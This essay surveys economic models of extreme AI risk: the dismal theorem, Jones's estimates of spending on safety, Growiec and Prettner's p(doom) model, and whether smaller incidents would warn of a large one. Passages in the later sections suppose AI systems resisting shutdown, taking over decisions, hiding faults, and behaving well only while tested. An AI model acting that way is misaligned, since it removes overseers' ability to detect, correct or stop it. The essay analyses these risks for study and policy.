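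A numerical example shows why the last step matters. In one future, consumption falls to a hundredth of today's level, and in a worse one it falls to a ten-thousandth. An extra unit of consumption is needed 10,000 times more in the worse future. Under a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 (measured in logarithms), the worse future is tens of trillions of times less likely, so it barely affects the total. Under a fat-tailed curve, it might be only 1,000 times less likely, and it would contribute ten times as much as the milder one.

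More data would make the tail thinner, but no finite amount would remove the problem. Weitzman therefore put a floor, *D*, under consumption, which keeps the value of an extra unit of future consumption finite. The theorem states that this value grows without limit as *D* approaches zero. If *D* is 1 per cent of present consumption, an extra unit can be worth at most about 10,000 times what it is worth today. If *D* is 0.1 per cent, the limit is about a million times. Weitzman acknowledged that the floor was artificial, but thought it better than the alternatives.

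### Nordhaus's reply

The climate economist William Nordhaus first replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009). He agreed that the choice of probability distribution was important but argued that the theorem applied only under limited conditions. His 2010 paper illustrates the theorem with building rules near an earthquake fault. Planners who prepare for the worst earthquake in a century might keep buildings 100 metres from the fault. Normally, accounting for rarer earthquakes changes this distance only slightly. If the theorem held, the safe distance would keep growing, to 200 metres, then 400, then 1,000, and planners could never settle on one.

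Nordhaus argues that this happens only if the value of extra consumption rises without limit as consumption approaches zero and the tail is very fat. He tested the second condition using output per person in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. Larger falls in output were rarer, and the pattern suggested that θ would have to be at least 4 for the theorem to hold. Weitzman considered 2 plausible.

This evidence is less reassuring than it looks. Nordhaus estimated the thickness of the tail from a cumulative distribution, for which the threshold is about 3. For the worst disasters, with falls of more than 70 per cent, his estimate of the thickness is about 2.4, with a wide margin of error. The most extreme observations all come from Liberia. Like other historical records, these figures cover only disasters that people survived.

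Nordhaus's point about policy is stronger. An infinite expected loss does not by itself justify any action, because the case for acting depends on how much the action would change the loss. For example, if nobody could deflect the largest asteroids, the danger they pose should not affect how much we spend on deflecting smaller ones. Likewise, someone who thinks an AI catastrophe would be immeasurably bad still has to show that a proposed safeguard would make it less likely.

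In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), Weitzman accepted that no society would spend its entire income to avoid a catastrophe. He wrote that economists can easily get a finite answer by limiting the possible loss or cutting off the tail of the probability distribution. But the answer then depends heavily on where they put the limit, and little evidence guides that choice. *High Impact, Low Probability* (2011) tested the issue in a climate model and found some support for both sides. Unlikely extremes strongly affected the welfare estimates, but the discount rate could also matter under plausible assumptions.

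Weitzman's model has only two dates, so people cannot change course between them. Critics, including Nordhaus, replied that people could watch for warning signs and respond. Weitzman doubted that they could respond in time, because about 35 per cent of any carbon dioxide added to the atmosphere remains after a century and about 20 per cent after a thousand years. AI has no such physical delay, so his reason for doubt does not directly apply to it.

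In *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011), Nordhaus concludes that no universal rule determines when cost-benefit analysis applies. His 2010 paper lists asteroids and "robotic enslavement" among the other dangers that justify attention to extreme events.

The survival term limits the loss from extinction. Humanity cannot lose more than its entire future, which in the earlier example is worth 50 at a 2 per cent discount rate. An economist can therefore put a finite value on extinction despite the dismal theorem. But that value depends on the discount rate and on *D*, and the economist must also estimate how likely extinction is.

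### Do standard preferences suit this kind of risk?

The standard welfare formula adds up welfare over time and then averages across possible futures. Bommier, Lanz and Zuber (2014), in *Models-as-Usual for Unusual Risks?*, question whether this is a sensible way to judge the risk of collapse. Under this formula, a planner who does not discount the future would be indifferent between a certain collapse in 100 years and a coin toss between collapse today and collapse in 200 years, because the average wait is the same. Many people would prefer the certain 100 years.

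Bommier and colleagues compare the standard formula with one that allows for this preference. If *V* is the total welfare that people enjoy before the collapse, the planner values it at

(1 − e^(−ε*V*)) / ε,

where ε measures how strongly the planner dislikes uncertainty about the total. With welfare of 1 a year and ε equal to 0.01, the certain century is worth 63 and the coin toss 43.

Even a patient planner with these preferences gives less weight to later consumption, because it arrives only if civilisation has already lasted a long time, and total welfare is then already large. When consumption and the hazard rate are constant, the new formula can therefore produce the same discount rate as the old one. An economist could not tell from a society's interest rates and savings which formula it followed.

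However, the two formulas give very different values for preventing a collapse. With a 2 per cent discount rate and a 0.2 per cent hazard again, avoiding an immediate collapse is worth 45.5 years of present welfare, in terms of present consumption, under the standard formula. Under the alternative, it is worth 500 years by the paper's equations, 11 times as much, even though both formulas discount future consumption at 2.2 per cent. In a climate simulation, switching to the alternative affected policy roughly as much as making the hazard 100 times greater.

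Bommier and colleagues do not claim that the alternative is better. It can lead a planner to choose policies that reduce the risk to society as a whole but do not give individuals the best prospects. In the published version (2015), they conclude more narrowly that a fairly high discount rate can be compatible with strong action against an unlikely catastrophe. Anyone who rejects such action just because market interest rates are high is assuming, perhaps without realising it, that the standard formula is correct.

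### Limits and choices

Economists choose whether to include a survival term in a model, whether the hazard depends on what people do, and whether the planner dislikes uncertainty about when a collapse might come. When a model excludes extinction, it is usually because of one of these choices, which is often reasonable for the question being studied. Critics can fairly object if someone then uses that model to argue that extinction is not worth worrying about.

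Better modelling cannot produce a reliable probability for something that has never happened. Weitzman worried about having too few observations of extreme climate change. There are no observations of unrecoverable catastrophes caused by AI, so economists, like engineers and philosophers, have to base any hazard rate on judgement about the technology and the people who control it.

Economists also cannot observe what the survival of civilisation is worth. They can infer how people value small risks to their own lives from the wages that dangerous jobs pay, but there is no comparable market for the survival of humanity. Setting *D* by the value of one person's life assumes that the end of humanity is no worse than the deaths of the people alive at the time. Economists can calculate what follows from that assumption or another, but choosing between them is partly a moral question.

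Korinek and colleagues could add extinction to their scenarios for the American economy in 2030 with one extra symbol. But they would also need a yearly hazard rate, which they could not estimate from their data on wages, output and jobs.

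## What is it worth to prevent a loss that cannot be repaired?

Economists can assume a probability of AI catastrophe, even if they cannot measure it, and ask how much people should pay to reduce it. Governments answer similar questions when they decide whether a crash barrier or a limit on air pollution is worth its cost. They use the value of a statistical life, which is based on what people pay for small reductions in their own risk of death.

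Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a one in 100,000 risk of dying. Together they would pay $10 million and prevent one death on average, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. Nobody in the group has said how much money they would accept in exchange for certain death. US agencies routinely use figures of $10 million or more.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applies this figure to AI. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than America's annual GDP per person of about $85,000. Spread over the ten or twenty years before the danger arrived, the cost would be between 5 and 10 per cent of income a year. Jones then adjusts for how much of the risk the money would remove.

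The Covid-19 pandemic offers a rough comparison. It killed about 0.3 per cent of people, and Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP by limiting their activity. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large. Jones is cautious about the comparison because the pandemic was short and there is little reason to think that 4 per cent was the right amount.

### Consumption now or survival later

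In Jones's model, people divide their income between consumption and safety. After about ten years, humanity either goes extinct or survives and never faces the danger again. Spending more on safety means consuming less now in return for a better chance of a long life.

The best division is the one at which a little more money would do equal good on either side. Economists call this the first-order condition:

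*u*′(*c*) = −δ′(*x*) × β*V*

- *u*′(*c*) is the extra welfare from a little more consumption now.
- *x* is spending on safety, δ(*x*) is the chance of extinction at that level of spending, and −δ′(*x*) is how much a little more spending lowers it.
- *V* is the welfare that people would enjoy over the rest of their lives if they survived, and β discounts it to the present.

If *s* is the share of income that goes to safety, the same condition becomes

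*s* / (1 − *s*) = effectiveness of spending × risk × value of life.

Effectiveness here means the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. Jones supposes that it is at least 0.01, so that 1 per cent more spending would lower a 1 per cent risk to 0.9999 per cent. The value of life is $10 million divided by yearly consumption of $56,000 per person, or about 180 years' consumption. The product is

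0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%,

so people should spend roughly 1.8 per cent of output on safety.

### The full calculation

Jones then replaces the guess of 0.01 with a curve on which each additional dollar removes less risk than the last. The baseline case assumes a 1 per cent risk, half of which cannot be removed at any level of spending. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of the rest. The baseline also assumes that the danger arrives in ten years and that risk aversion (θ) is 2.

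In the March 2025 version of the paper, the best level of spending is then 15.8 per cent of GDP in each of the ten years. It lowers the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. The result is so much higher than 1.8 per cent because the effectiveness of spending is now 0.275 instead of 0.01. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Change from the baseline | Best yearly spending, as a share of GDP |
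|---|---|
| No change | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5 per cent | 8.3% |
| The risk is 2 per cent | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A statistical life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn assumptions, including risks between 0 and 2 per cent. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. In a third of the simulations, it was best to spend nothing, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. Raising the highest possible risk from 2 to 10 per cent increased the average to 20.7 per cent. In a later version, published as a chapter of *The Economics of Transformative AI* (2025), Jones still concludes that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year is justified in most cases.

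### A problem with the units

The baseline result in the March 2025 version is hard to reconcile with the value of life it is based on. Jones estimates that people would pay about 60 per cent of one year's GDP to remove all the risk that money can remove. Yet the baseline spending of 15.8 per cent of GDP for ten years costs 158 per cent of one year's GDP and removes only two thirds of that risk. In dollars, each person pays about $134,000 for a cut in risk worth about $33,000.

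The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. The equation expresses the value of life in years of consumption and bases the fall in risk on ten years of safety spending, but it includes only one year of that spending in the cost.

Counting all ten years of cost greatly changes the answer. Under the baseline assumptions, people should spend nothing unless the risk is above about 2.4 per cent. They should spend 8.3 per cent of GDP if the risk is 5 per cent, and 15.8 per cent if it is 10 per cent. The simpler estimate of 1.8 per cent is right for a single year's spending, but spread over a decade it falls to about 0.18 per cent a year.

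Large spending can still be justified, but only if the risk is larger or the spending more effective than the baseline assumes. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question. But those researchers were not forecasting only the next ten years, so their estimates cannot be used directly in the model.

How effective the first few billion dollars are may matter more than anything else. A $1 billion programme costs each American about $3. At $10 million a life, it is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by about one in three million, even counting only American lives and ignoring everyone born later. A good programme might easily achieve that, but a bad one might achieve nothing. We cannot use Jones's curve to tell them apart, because it starts from a guess about what a whole year's GDP would buy.

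### How much risk could faster growth justify?

Jones's earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma*, is about how large a risk of extinction people should accept in return for the benefits of AI. In its simplest model, using AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year but carries a 1 per cent yearly risk of killing everyone. Without AI, consumption stays constant.

Jones puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, or six times yearly consumption. In his model, people should keep using AI until that multiple reaches the growth rate divided by the risk, which is 10 in this case. The multiple rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less use for extra consumption. How fast it rises depends on θ.

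If θ is 1, consumption has to grow 55-fold before the multiple reaches 10, so people would use the AI for 40 years and accept a one in three chance of extinction. If θ is 2, they would stop after four and a half years, when consumption had risen by 57 per cent and the total risk had reached 4 per cent. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, the growth rate divided by the risk is only 5, so they should never start using the AI, for either value of θ.

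A second model allows for 2 per cent growth without AI and treats the risk as a single gamble at the start. The table shows the highest chance of extinction worth accepting. In the last two columns, AI also cuts the yearly death rate from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| θ | 10 per cent growth | Infinite consumption | 10 per cent growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
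|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

Infinite consumption adds little when θ is 2 because welfare then has an upper limit. On a scale where a year of life today is worth 6, no amount of consumption can raise its value above 7. With ordinary growth, the discounted average over the future would already be 6.5. AI can therefore add at most 0.5, which is worth a risk of 0.5 / 7, or 7.1 per cent.

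Disagreement about θ matters much less when the gains are small. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), which summarises Jones's article in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, gives an illustrative case in which AI replaces all cognitive labour and GDP rises by 19 per cent. If consumption also rose permanently by 19 per cent, and would otherwise have stayed constant, the acceptable risk would be 2.8 per cent for a θ of 1 and 2.4 per cent for a θ of 3.

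According to SIEPR's *Stanford economist Charles Jones named to Federal Reserve task force*, Jones went on leave from Stanford in 2026 to join The Anthropic Institute, the research arm of one of the companies whose technology these papers assess. In the 2023 working paper version of *The A.I. Dilemma*, he declared that he had nothing to disclose.

### Why longer lives change the answer

Extra consumption becomes less valuable as people grow richer, but an extra year of life does not lose value in the same way. Jones describes longer life and extinction risk as "in the same units". Both change the chance that a person will be alive in a given year.

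The effect is easiest to see if consumption never changes. People in the model discount the future by 1 per cent a year and face a 1 per cent yearly chance of dying, so the future is worth 1 / 0.02, or 50 years of present welfare. Halving the death rate raises this to 1 / 0.015, or about 67 years. With a 25 per cent chance of losing everything, the expected value is 50 years, the same as before, so people would accept a risk of up to 25 per cent for the longer lives alone.

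The managing editor's summary of the 2026 article also suggests that better health could matter more than economic growth. This is a serious argument for developing AI, but Jones assumes for the sake of the example that everyone's death rate is halved, which would be an extraordinary achievement. Slower and safer medical research might also deliver some of the same benefit, and that part would not be a gain from taking the gamble.

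Jones's limits also compare using AI now with never using it. Someone who would accept a 5 per cent risk rather than never use AI might still prefer to wait ten years if the risk would then be 1 per cent. Jones acknowledges that delay may be best while safety work can still lower the risk. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs and a Summary for Non-economists* adds a possible pause to the simple model. It also allows for growth without AI, which weakens the case for accepting a high risk.

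### When AI takes over for good

Jones treats the danger as a single event that people either survive or do not. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also consider dangers that appear later. They study transformative AI, meaning AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people, and divide the path to catastrophe into four probabilities:

- *p*₁: transformative AI arrives.
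- *p*₂: it then takes over the most important decisions.
- *p*₃: its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start.
- *p*₄: its goals are good at first, but it cannot correct them when circumstances change.

The chance of catastrophe is

*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ + *p*₁ × *p*₂ × (1 − *p*₃) × *p*₄.

If all four probabilities are one half, the result is about 19 per cent.

The catastrophe could take several forms. An AI might give no weight to people's welfare, or measure it in a way that leaves out something they need, such as fresh water. It might count something deadly as a benefit, ignore side effects of growth that build up over time, or stop working after people have come to depend on it.

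Growiec and Prettner assume that people cannot reverse a takeover. They expect AI's abilities to keep growing much faster than those of humans, and they expect an AI with almost any goal to resist being switched off, since it could not achieve the goal afterwards. Developers would therefore have to get its goals right at the first critical attempt. If people instead had an even chance of regaining control in time to prevent the harm, the 19 per cent would fall to about 9 per cent.

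They also assume that explosive growth requires a takeover, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold the economy back. So they compare 30 per cent growth under AI control with 1.75 per cent under human control, although they expect transformative AI to raise growth even if people stay in charge. A higher figure for human control would make the gamble less attractive.

The table shows the highest risk of immediate extinction they find acceptable with 30 per cent growth and a 3 per cent discount rate. The third column gives the value of a year of life implied by their welfare formula, and the last column repeats the calculation with the value in *The A.I. Dilemma*, six years' consumption.

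| θ | Acceptable risk | Value of a year of life, in years' consumption | Acceptable risk if that value is 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certainty | 3 | Anything short of certainty |
| 1 | 45% | 11 | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 430 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 47,000 | 8% |

(One passage of the paper misprints the 0.28 per cent as 0.0028 per cent.)

When θ is 0.7, welfare eventually grows by 9 per cent a year, three times the discount rate. Total discounted welfare is therefore infinite, and any chance of reaching it outweighs any finite loss. When θ is above 1, welfare has an upper limit and people accept far less risk.

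But the extremely low figures for θ of 1.5 and 2 depend mostly on how Growiec and Prettner value life. Their formula sets welfare to zero at a subsistence level of about one 47,000th of present consumption. This implies that someone who now spends $47,000 a year would still have a life worth living on just over a dollar a year, which makes a present-day life enormously valuable compared with anything more money could add to it. If life were valued closer to what people's spending on safety implies, a planner with a θ of 1.5 would accept a 16 per cent risk instead of 0.28 per cent.

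Growiec and Prettner also calculate what people should pay to make a takeover safe. With a θ of 1, they should give up 87.5 per cent of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10 per cent chance of immediate extinction. Consumption in that scenario grows by 30 per cent a year, so people who make this sacrifice reach each level of consumption only about seven years later. The figure is therefore a poor guide to what a country with ordinary growth should spend today.

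They conclude that the world greatly underinvests in AI safety. One estimate they cite put spending on reducing catastrophic risk from AI at about $50 million in 2020, when companies were spending billions on making AI more capable. Spending on reducing the risk has surely risen since. By comparison, 1 per cent of American GDP is nearly $300 billion.

### Growth that also pays for safety

Growth can increase the danger and also provide the means to reduce it. Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell, whose work Growiec and Prettner adapt, model a hazard rate that rises with consumption and falls with spending on safety. As people grow richer, they value extra consumption less and survival more, so they devote a larger share of output to safety, and the hazard rate first rises and then falls.

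Aschenbrenner and Trammell call the dangerous middle period a "time of perils", in which people are advanced enough to face great risks but not rich enough to pay for sufficient protection. Jones, describing their result, notes that faster growth may then be safer because people get through this period sooner. With a hazard of 0.2 per cent a year, the chance of extinction over a century-long period is 18 per cent. If growth were twice as fast and the period lasted fifty years, the chance would be under 10 per cent.

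This works only if the yearly hazard depends on how rich people are, not on how fast they became rich. If safety research takes time regardless of budget, doubling the speed of growth could double the yearly hazard and cancel the benefit. People also have to choose to spend the money on safety. In Growiec and Prettner's version, humanity avoids eventual extinction only if the share of output people consume falls towards zero quickly enough. And if an AI with fixed goals ran the economy and ignored the danger, it would not pay for safety however rich the world became.

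Martin and Pindyck use the value of a statistical life to estimate the gains from averting catastrophes. The gain from removing one danger also depends on which others remain. As a simple illustration, suppose the future is worth 100 and two independent dangers each have a 20 per cent chance of ending it. The expected value is then 64. Removing one danger raises it to 80, a gain of 16, and removing the second raises it to 100, a gain of 20. Preventing a pandemic therefore makes AI safety more valuable, because the future that AI safety protects is less likely to be lost to something else.

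### From one person's risk to everyone's

All these calculations value the end of humanity by adding up individual deaths. If each of eight billion people independently faced a 1 per cent risk of death, about 80 million would die. A 1 per cent chance that everyone would die together has the same expected number of deaths, so the calculations give the same value to preventing it.

Yet humanity could recover from the first disaster but not from the second. Jones concedes that many people see these risks as different and that accounting for this could lower the acceptable risk. Growiec and Prettner cite research in evolutionary theory suggesting that people should fear a risk shared by everyone more than an equal risk to themselves alone, because a population can replace individuals who die but cannot recover if everyone dies at once.

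What people pay to avoid small risks also becomes a less reliable guide as the risk grows. Someone who pays $100 to avoid a one in 100,000 risk of death could not pay $10 million to avoid certain death. The payments also depend on income, and an average hides the disagreement between rich and poor. Jones points out that poorer people gain more from extra consumption and may be more willing to gamble on AI, while richer people have more to lose. Growiec and Prettner add that a few political leaders or heads of AI companies who are unusually willing to take risks may decide for everyone.

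The value of a statistical life also covers only death, but people could survive permanently losing control or the capacity to rebuild. Growiec and Prettner include permanent disempowerment in their definition of catastrophe but assign it zero welfare, as if everyone had died. A reader who thinks life under AI rule could still be worth living has reason to estimate a smaller loss.

### People who are not yet born

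Jones's main results count only people alive today. Adding an equal number of future people, each with a full life ahead, raises optimal spending on prevention from 15.8 to 29.5 per cent of GDP in the March 2025 version.

If the calculation counts all ten years of cost and keeps the other baseline assumptions, the best level of spending on a 1 per cent risk is zero when future people do not count. When they do count, it is about 5 per cent of GDP if they are as numerous as the present population, 27 per cent if they are ten times as numerous and 49 per cent if they are a hundred times as numerous. Humanity could last long enough for there to be far more future people than that.

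In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue against basing public policy on the size of the future, because that argument would justify reducing the risk even if it required extreme sacrifices from people alive now. They think democratic governments cannot adopt such a policy. They maintain that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes, including those from AI.

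Giving more weight to the future does not always make people more cautious either. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, with infinite consumption and a θ of 2, Jones finds that a lower discount rate cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent if AI does not lengthen lives. If AI halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 per cent, because every later generation would live longer too. Part of this increase comes from assuming that the birth rate stays the same, so longer lives also make the population grow faster. In another example, where the number of births each year is fixed and AI doubles the length of life, a planner who gives all generations equal weight would accept up to a 50 per cent chance that there are no later generations.

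## Would smaller AI incidents lead to correction before a large one?

Paying for safety research is one way to reduce the risk from AI. Learning from accidents is another, and John Cochrane's comparison with aviation relies on it. For such learning to prevent an unrecoverable catastrophe from AI, four conditions have to hold:

1. Smaller incidents happen first, and people notice them.
2. These incidents reveal the cause of the catastrophe, or something close to it.
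3. People respond before the danger outgrows the response.
4. Those who have to respond are alive, and can still stop or replace the AI systems involved.

If each of the four conditions had an independent 80 per cent chance of holding, all four would hold 41 per cent of the time. A single problem could also make several of them fail. For example, an AI system that hid its faults would keep people from noticing incidents and from finding their cause.

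### The case for resilience

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for relying on correction in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to change how they work, and slowest where mistakes are dangerous. They also distinguish what an AI system can do from the power people give it. A hospital puts a program in charge of patients only after it has worked reliably on less important tasks, however well it did in a test. A program that misread its instructions in dangerous ways would fail on those earlier tasks, where it would do little harm.

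If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, small incidents will come before any large one. Nobody can predict exactly which harms will occur, so they recommend resilience, which means preparing to limit damage and learn from it quickly. They want governments to require companies to report incidents, protect whistleblowers, and strengthen defences that would help against many threats, such as computer security and pandemic preparedness. They oppose confining powerful AI to a few trusted organisations, partly because a failure at one of them could then affect everyone.

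Most of these measures make sense whatever one expects from AI. But resilience is the ability to recover from harm, so the approach works only for harm that a society survives. Narayanan and Kapoor recognize this limit, and they consider a catastrophic loss of control the most speculative of the risks they discuss.

### The first critical attempt

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, take the opposite view in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that engineers can safely test their methods only on AI systems too weak to overpower humanity, but the methods must then work on a system strong enough to do so. If they fail on that system, nobody will be left to improve them. That system also differs from all the earlier ones because it could gain by disobeying, and it may be clever enough to recognise a test and behave well until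 the test is over.

Yudkowsky had earlier called this the "first critical try". He allows that engineers may have made thousands of attempts with weaker systems by then. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers can test for years on the ground but cannot reach once it has left.

Space probes also show that a first attempt can succeed, since NASA landed on Mars at its first try in 1976. But several Soviet landers had already failed there, and the space programme survived those failures, having lost only money and equipment.

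The two sides disagree mainly about how AI would acquire dangerous power. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to hand it over in small amounts and check the results each time, while Yudkowsky and Soares expect a sufficiently capable system to take it.

They also disagree about whether a failed attempt would come first. A system with a 5 per cent chance of seizing control would usually do better to wait until its chances improved. But if its developers were about to replace it, waiting would mean losing the chance altogether, so it might try and fail. A failed attempt would be the clearest warning people could get. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends on the first serious attempt coming from a system strong enough to win. They argue convincingly that tests on weak systems cannot prove a strong one safe, but less convincingly that such tests teach engineers nothing useful.

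### How much danger grows during a response

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the sentient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. He writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models could hardly program at all four years earlier, and that they now produce most of the code at the leading AI companies.

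Suppose the most harm that AI could do doubles every six months, and a government takes 18 months after an incident to put a new rule into effect. The potential harm doubles three times in that period, so it is eight times as large when the rule takes effect. The table shows the growth for other response times.

| Time taken to respond | Growth if harm doubles every 6 months | Growth if harm doubles every 12 months |
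|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 times | 1.06 times |
| 6 months | 2 times | 1.4 times |
| 18 months | 8 times | 2.8 times |
| 36 months | 64 times | 8 times |

Doubling the doubling time of harm limits its growth before regulators respond by as much as halving their response time does. This supports slower AI development as much as quicker regulators. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calls for slower development so that work on preventing the risks has time to keep up.

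An eightfold increase affects some responses more than others. A rule that limits damage to a fixed amount per incident may be useless by the time it takes effect, whereas a ban on a whole type of system works about as well as it would have earlier, if people can still enforce it.

Steady growth in potential harm would also leave time for several corrections. If the worst possible incident today would kill 1,000 people, potential harm would have to double 23 times to reach eight billion deaths. At one doubling every six months, that would take more than eleven years, enough time for seven responses of 18 months each. The argument from recovery is much weaker if potential harm jumps, for example because one new model can do something that no earlier model could.

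### How many warnings there might be

The sizes of many kinds of disaster roughly follow a power law, in which the chance that an event exceeds a given size falls by the same factor each time the size increases tenfold. Given that an event kills more than 1,000 people, the chance that it would kill at least *x* is

(*x* / 1,000)^(−α),

where a lower exponent α makes very large events more common. Eight billion is eight million times 1,000, so an α of 0.5 gives a chance of 8,000,000^(−0.5), or about 1 in 2,800.

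| Exponent α | Chance that the event would reach 1 million deaths | Chance that it would reach 8 billion deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 8 million |
| 0.5 | 1 in 32 | 1 in 2,800 |
| 0.2 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 24 |

An exponent of 1 matches the record of catastrophes since 1500, but the record of AI disasters is too short to estimate an exponent.

Even with an exponent of 0.2, people would on average live through 23 disasters before one killed everyone, and about five of the 23 would kill more than a million people. But there is still a 19 per cent chance that one of the first five disasters would kill everyone. With an exponent of 0.5, that chance is under 0.2 per cent.

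These figures are based on the assumption that large and small disasters have the same kind of cause. That is reasonable for earthquakes, since a fault can slip a little or a lot, but less so when someone chooses the size of the event. An AI system trying to take control would gain nothing from a small attempt that alerted everyone, so the first incident people see might be a very large one.

Shared causes of failure can also remove the small incidents that others would learn from. Imagine 1,000 hospitals, each using a different AI system with a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given year. About ten systems fail every year, and the other hospitals learn from them. If all 1,000 hospitals use the same system and it fails everywhere at once, the average is still ten failures a year, but 99 years out of 100 have none, and in the remaining year the system fails at every hospital. *Agentic AI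 Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) describes the same problem for AI agents built on one underlying model, where adding more agents does not reduce the risk they share.

A power law could also exaggerate the danger, because the formula ignores how hard it would be to reach the last scattered survivors.

### The value of waiting

If small incidents may not provide enough warning, people could delay using a technology until they understand it better. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out when such a delay is worthwhile, using the example of whether to develop a natural area. A society that leaves the area alone can still develop it later, but it cannot undo development after learning how valuable the area was. Keeping the choice open therefore has a value of its own, which economists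 call option value.

Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods. There is a 30 per cent chance that it is harmful, in which case it also does 25 of damage in each period. The expected damage is 7.5 per period, so people gain 2.5 per period on average, or 5 in total.

Now suppose that people cannot stop using the technology once they start, and that research will show between the two periods whether it is harmful. If they wait, they gain nothing in the first period and use the technology in the second only if it is safe, for an expected gain of 70 per cent of 10, or 7. Waiting is better than starting at once, even though the technology looks beneficial on average.

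If people could stop later, they should start immediately, because they would gain 2.5 in the first period and 7 in the second. Waiting is worthwhile in this example only because the decision is irreversible and people learn something in the meantime.

Arrow and Fisher's argument holds even if people do not dislike risk, but only if waiting is not itself irreversible. Someone who dies of a disease that AI would have cured cannot benefit when AI arrives later. A government that waits while its rivals go ahead may not have the same choice afterwards.

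### Gradual adoption or faster learning

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply similar reasoning to AI. In their model, each of many sectors can switch from an old technology to a faster-growing new one. There may be a disaster, in which the new technology turns out to have harmful uses across many sectors. If that happens, some sectors that have already switched cannot switch back. The longer the economy goes without a disaster, the less likely people think one is.

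In a simplified version with invented numbers, using AI brings each sector a gain of 2 a year. There is a 50 per cent chance that AI is the dangerous kind of technology, and if it is, the disaster has a 10 per cent chance of arriving each year. A sector that is using AI when the disaster arrives has a 50 per cent chance of being stuck with it. At the start, the yearly chance that a sector using AI gets stuck is therefore 50 per cent × 10 per cent × 50 per cent, or 2.5 per cent.

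A sector that would lose 60 by being stuck faces an expected loss of 1.5 a year, so it should start using AI at once. One that would lose 100 should wait about four years, until people put the chance that AI is dangerous at 40 per cent. One that would lose 400 should wait about 21 years, until they put it at 10 per cent. In the full model, the gains and losses grow over time, and it is best to adopt AI slowly at first and then faster.

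In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, faster technical progress can justify slower adoption. A more capable technology does more damage if it goes wrong, and when its future benefits are very large, a short delay gives up only a small part of them. Unregulated companies adopt too fast because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that governments that cannot set a separate tax for each sector may do well to ban AI in the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

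In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn just as fast whether or not anyone uses the technology, which Gans calls "lab learning". Gans instead assumes that people can discover a harm only through real use, and that wider use makes discovery more likely. The next table applies both assumptions to the earlier example. In its first two rows, research always reveals whether AI is harmful. In the right-hand column, the chance that AI is harmful is 42 per cent, so the expected damage is 10.5, slightly more than the benefit of 10. People who could learn nothing would therefore not use AI.

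| How people learn | Can they stop using AI? | Best early use if the chance of harm is 30 per cent | Best early use if it is 42 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| By waiting | Yes | 100% | None |
| By waiting | No | None | None |
| By using AI | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| By using AI | No | 78% | 46% |

(The January 2024 draft misprints the general formula for the last row. These figures come from the welfare equation behind it.)

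The second row supports delay and the third supports speed, because they assume different things about whether people can learn about the harm without using AI and whether they can stop once they know. The last row is a compromise in which people who expect AI to be beneficial should hold back a little, and those who are slightly pessimistic should use some AI anyway, at an expected loss, to find out whether they are wrong.

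Each assumption about learning is realistic for some harms. Laboratory tests can show whether a model will help someone design a weapon, but they are much less likely to show how students behave after several years with an AI tutor, because that depends on how teachers and other students respond. Gans also recommends keeping several approaches to AI under development, since regulators who discover a harm can switch to a safer approach only if one exists.

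All these calculations assume that people are still alive in the second period. In the last row of the table, bad news is useful because it stops people from expanding their use of AI from 78 per cent to 100, but nobody could act on the news if it were extinction. Those who survived the first period would have reason to be more confident, but using AI early would no longer help anyone avoid the harm.

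Gans acknowledges this limit, writing that the recent calls for delay mostly concern harms with precedents, such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks. In their 2023 working paper, Acemoglu and Lensman likewise give disinformation, mass unemployment and AI-aided cyberattacks as examples, and they refer readers to Jones for the different welfare formula that extinction may require.

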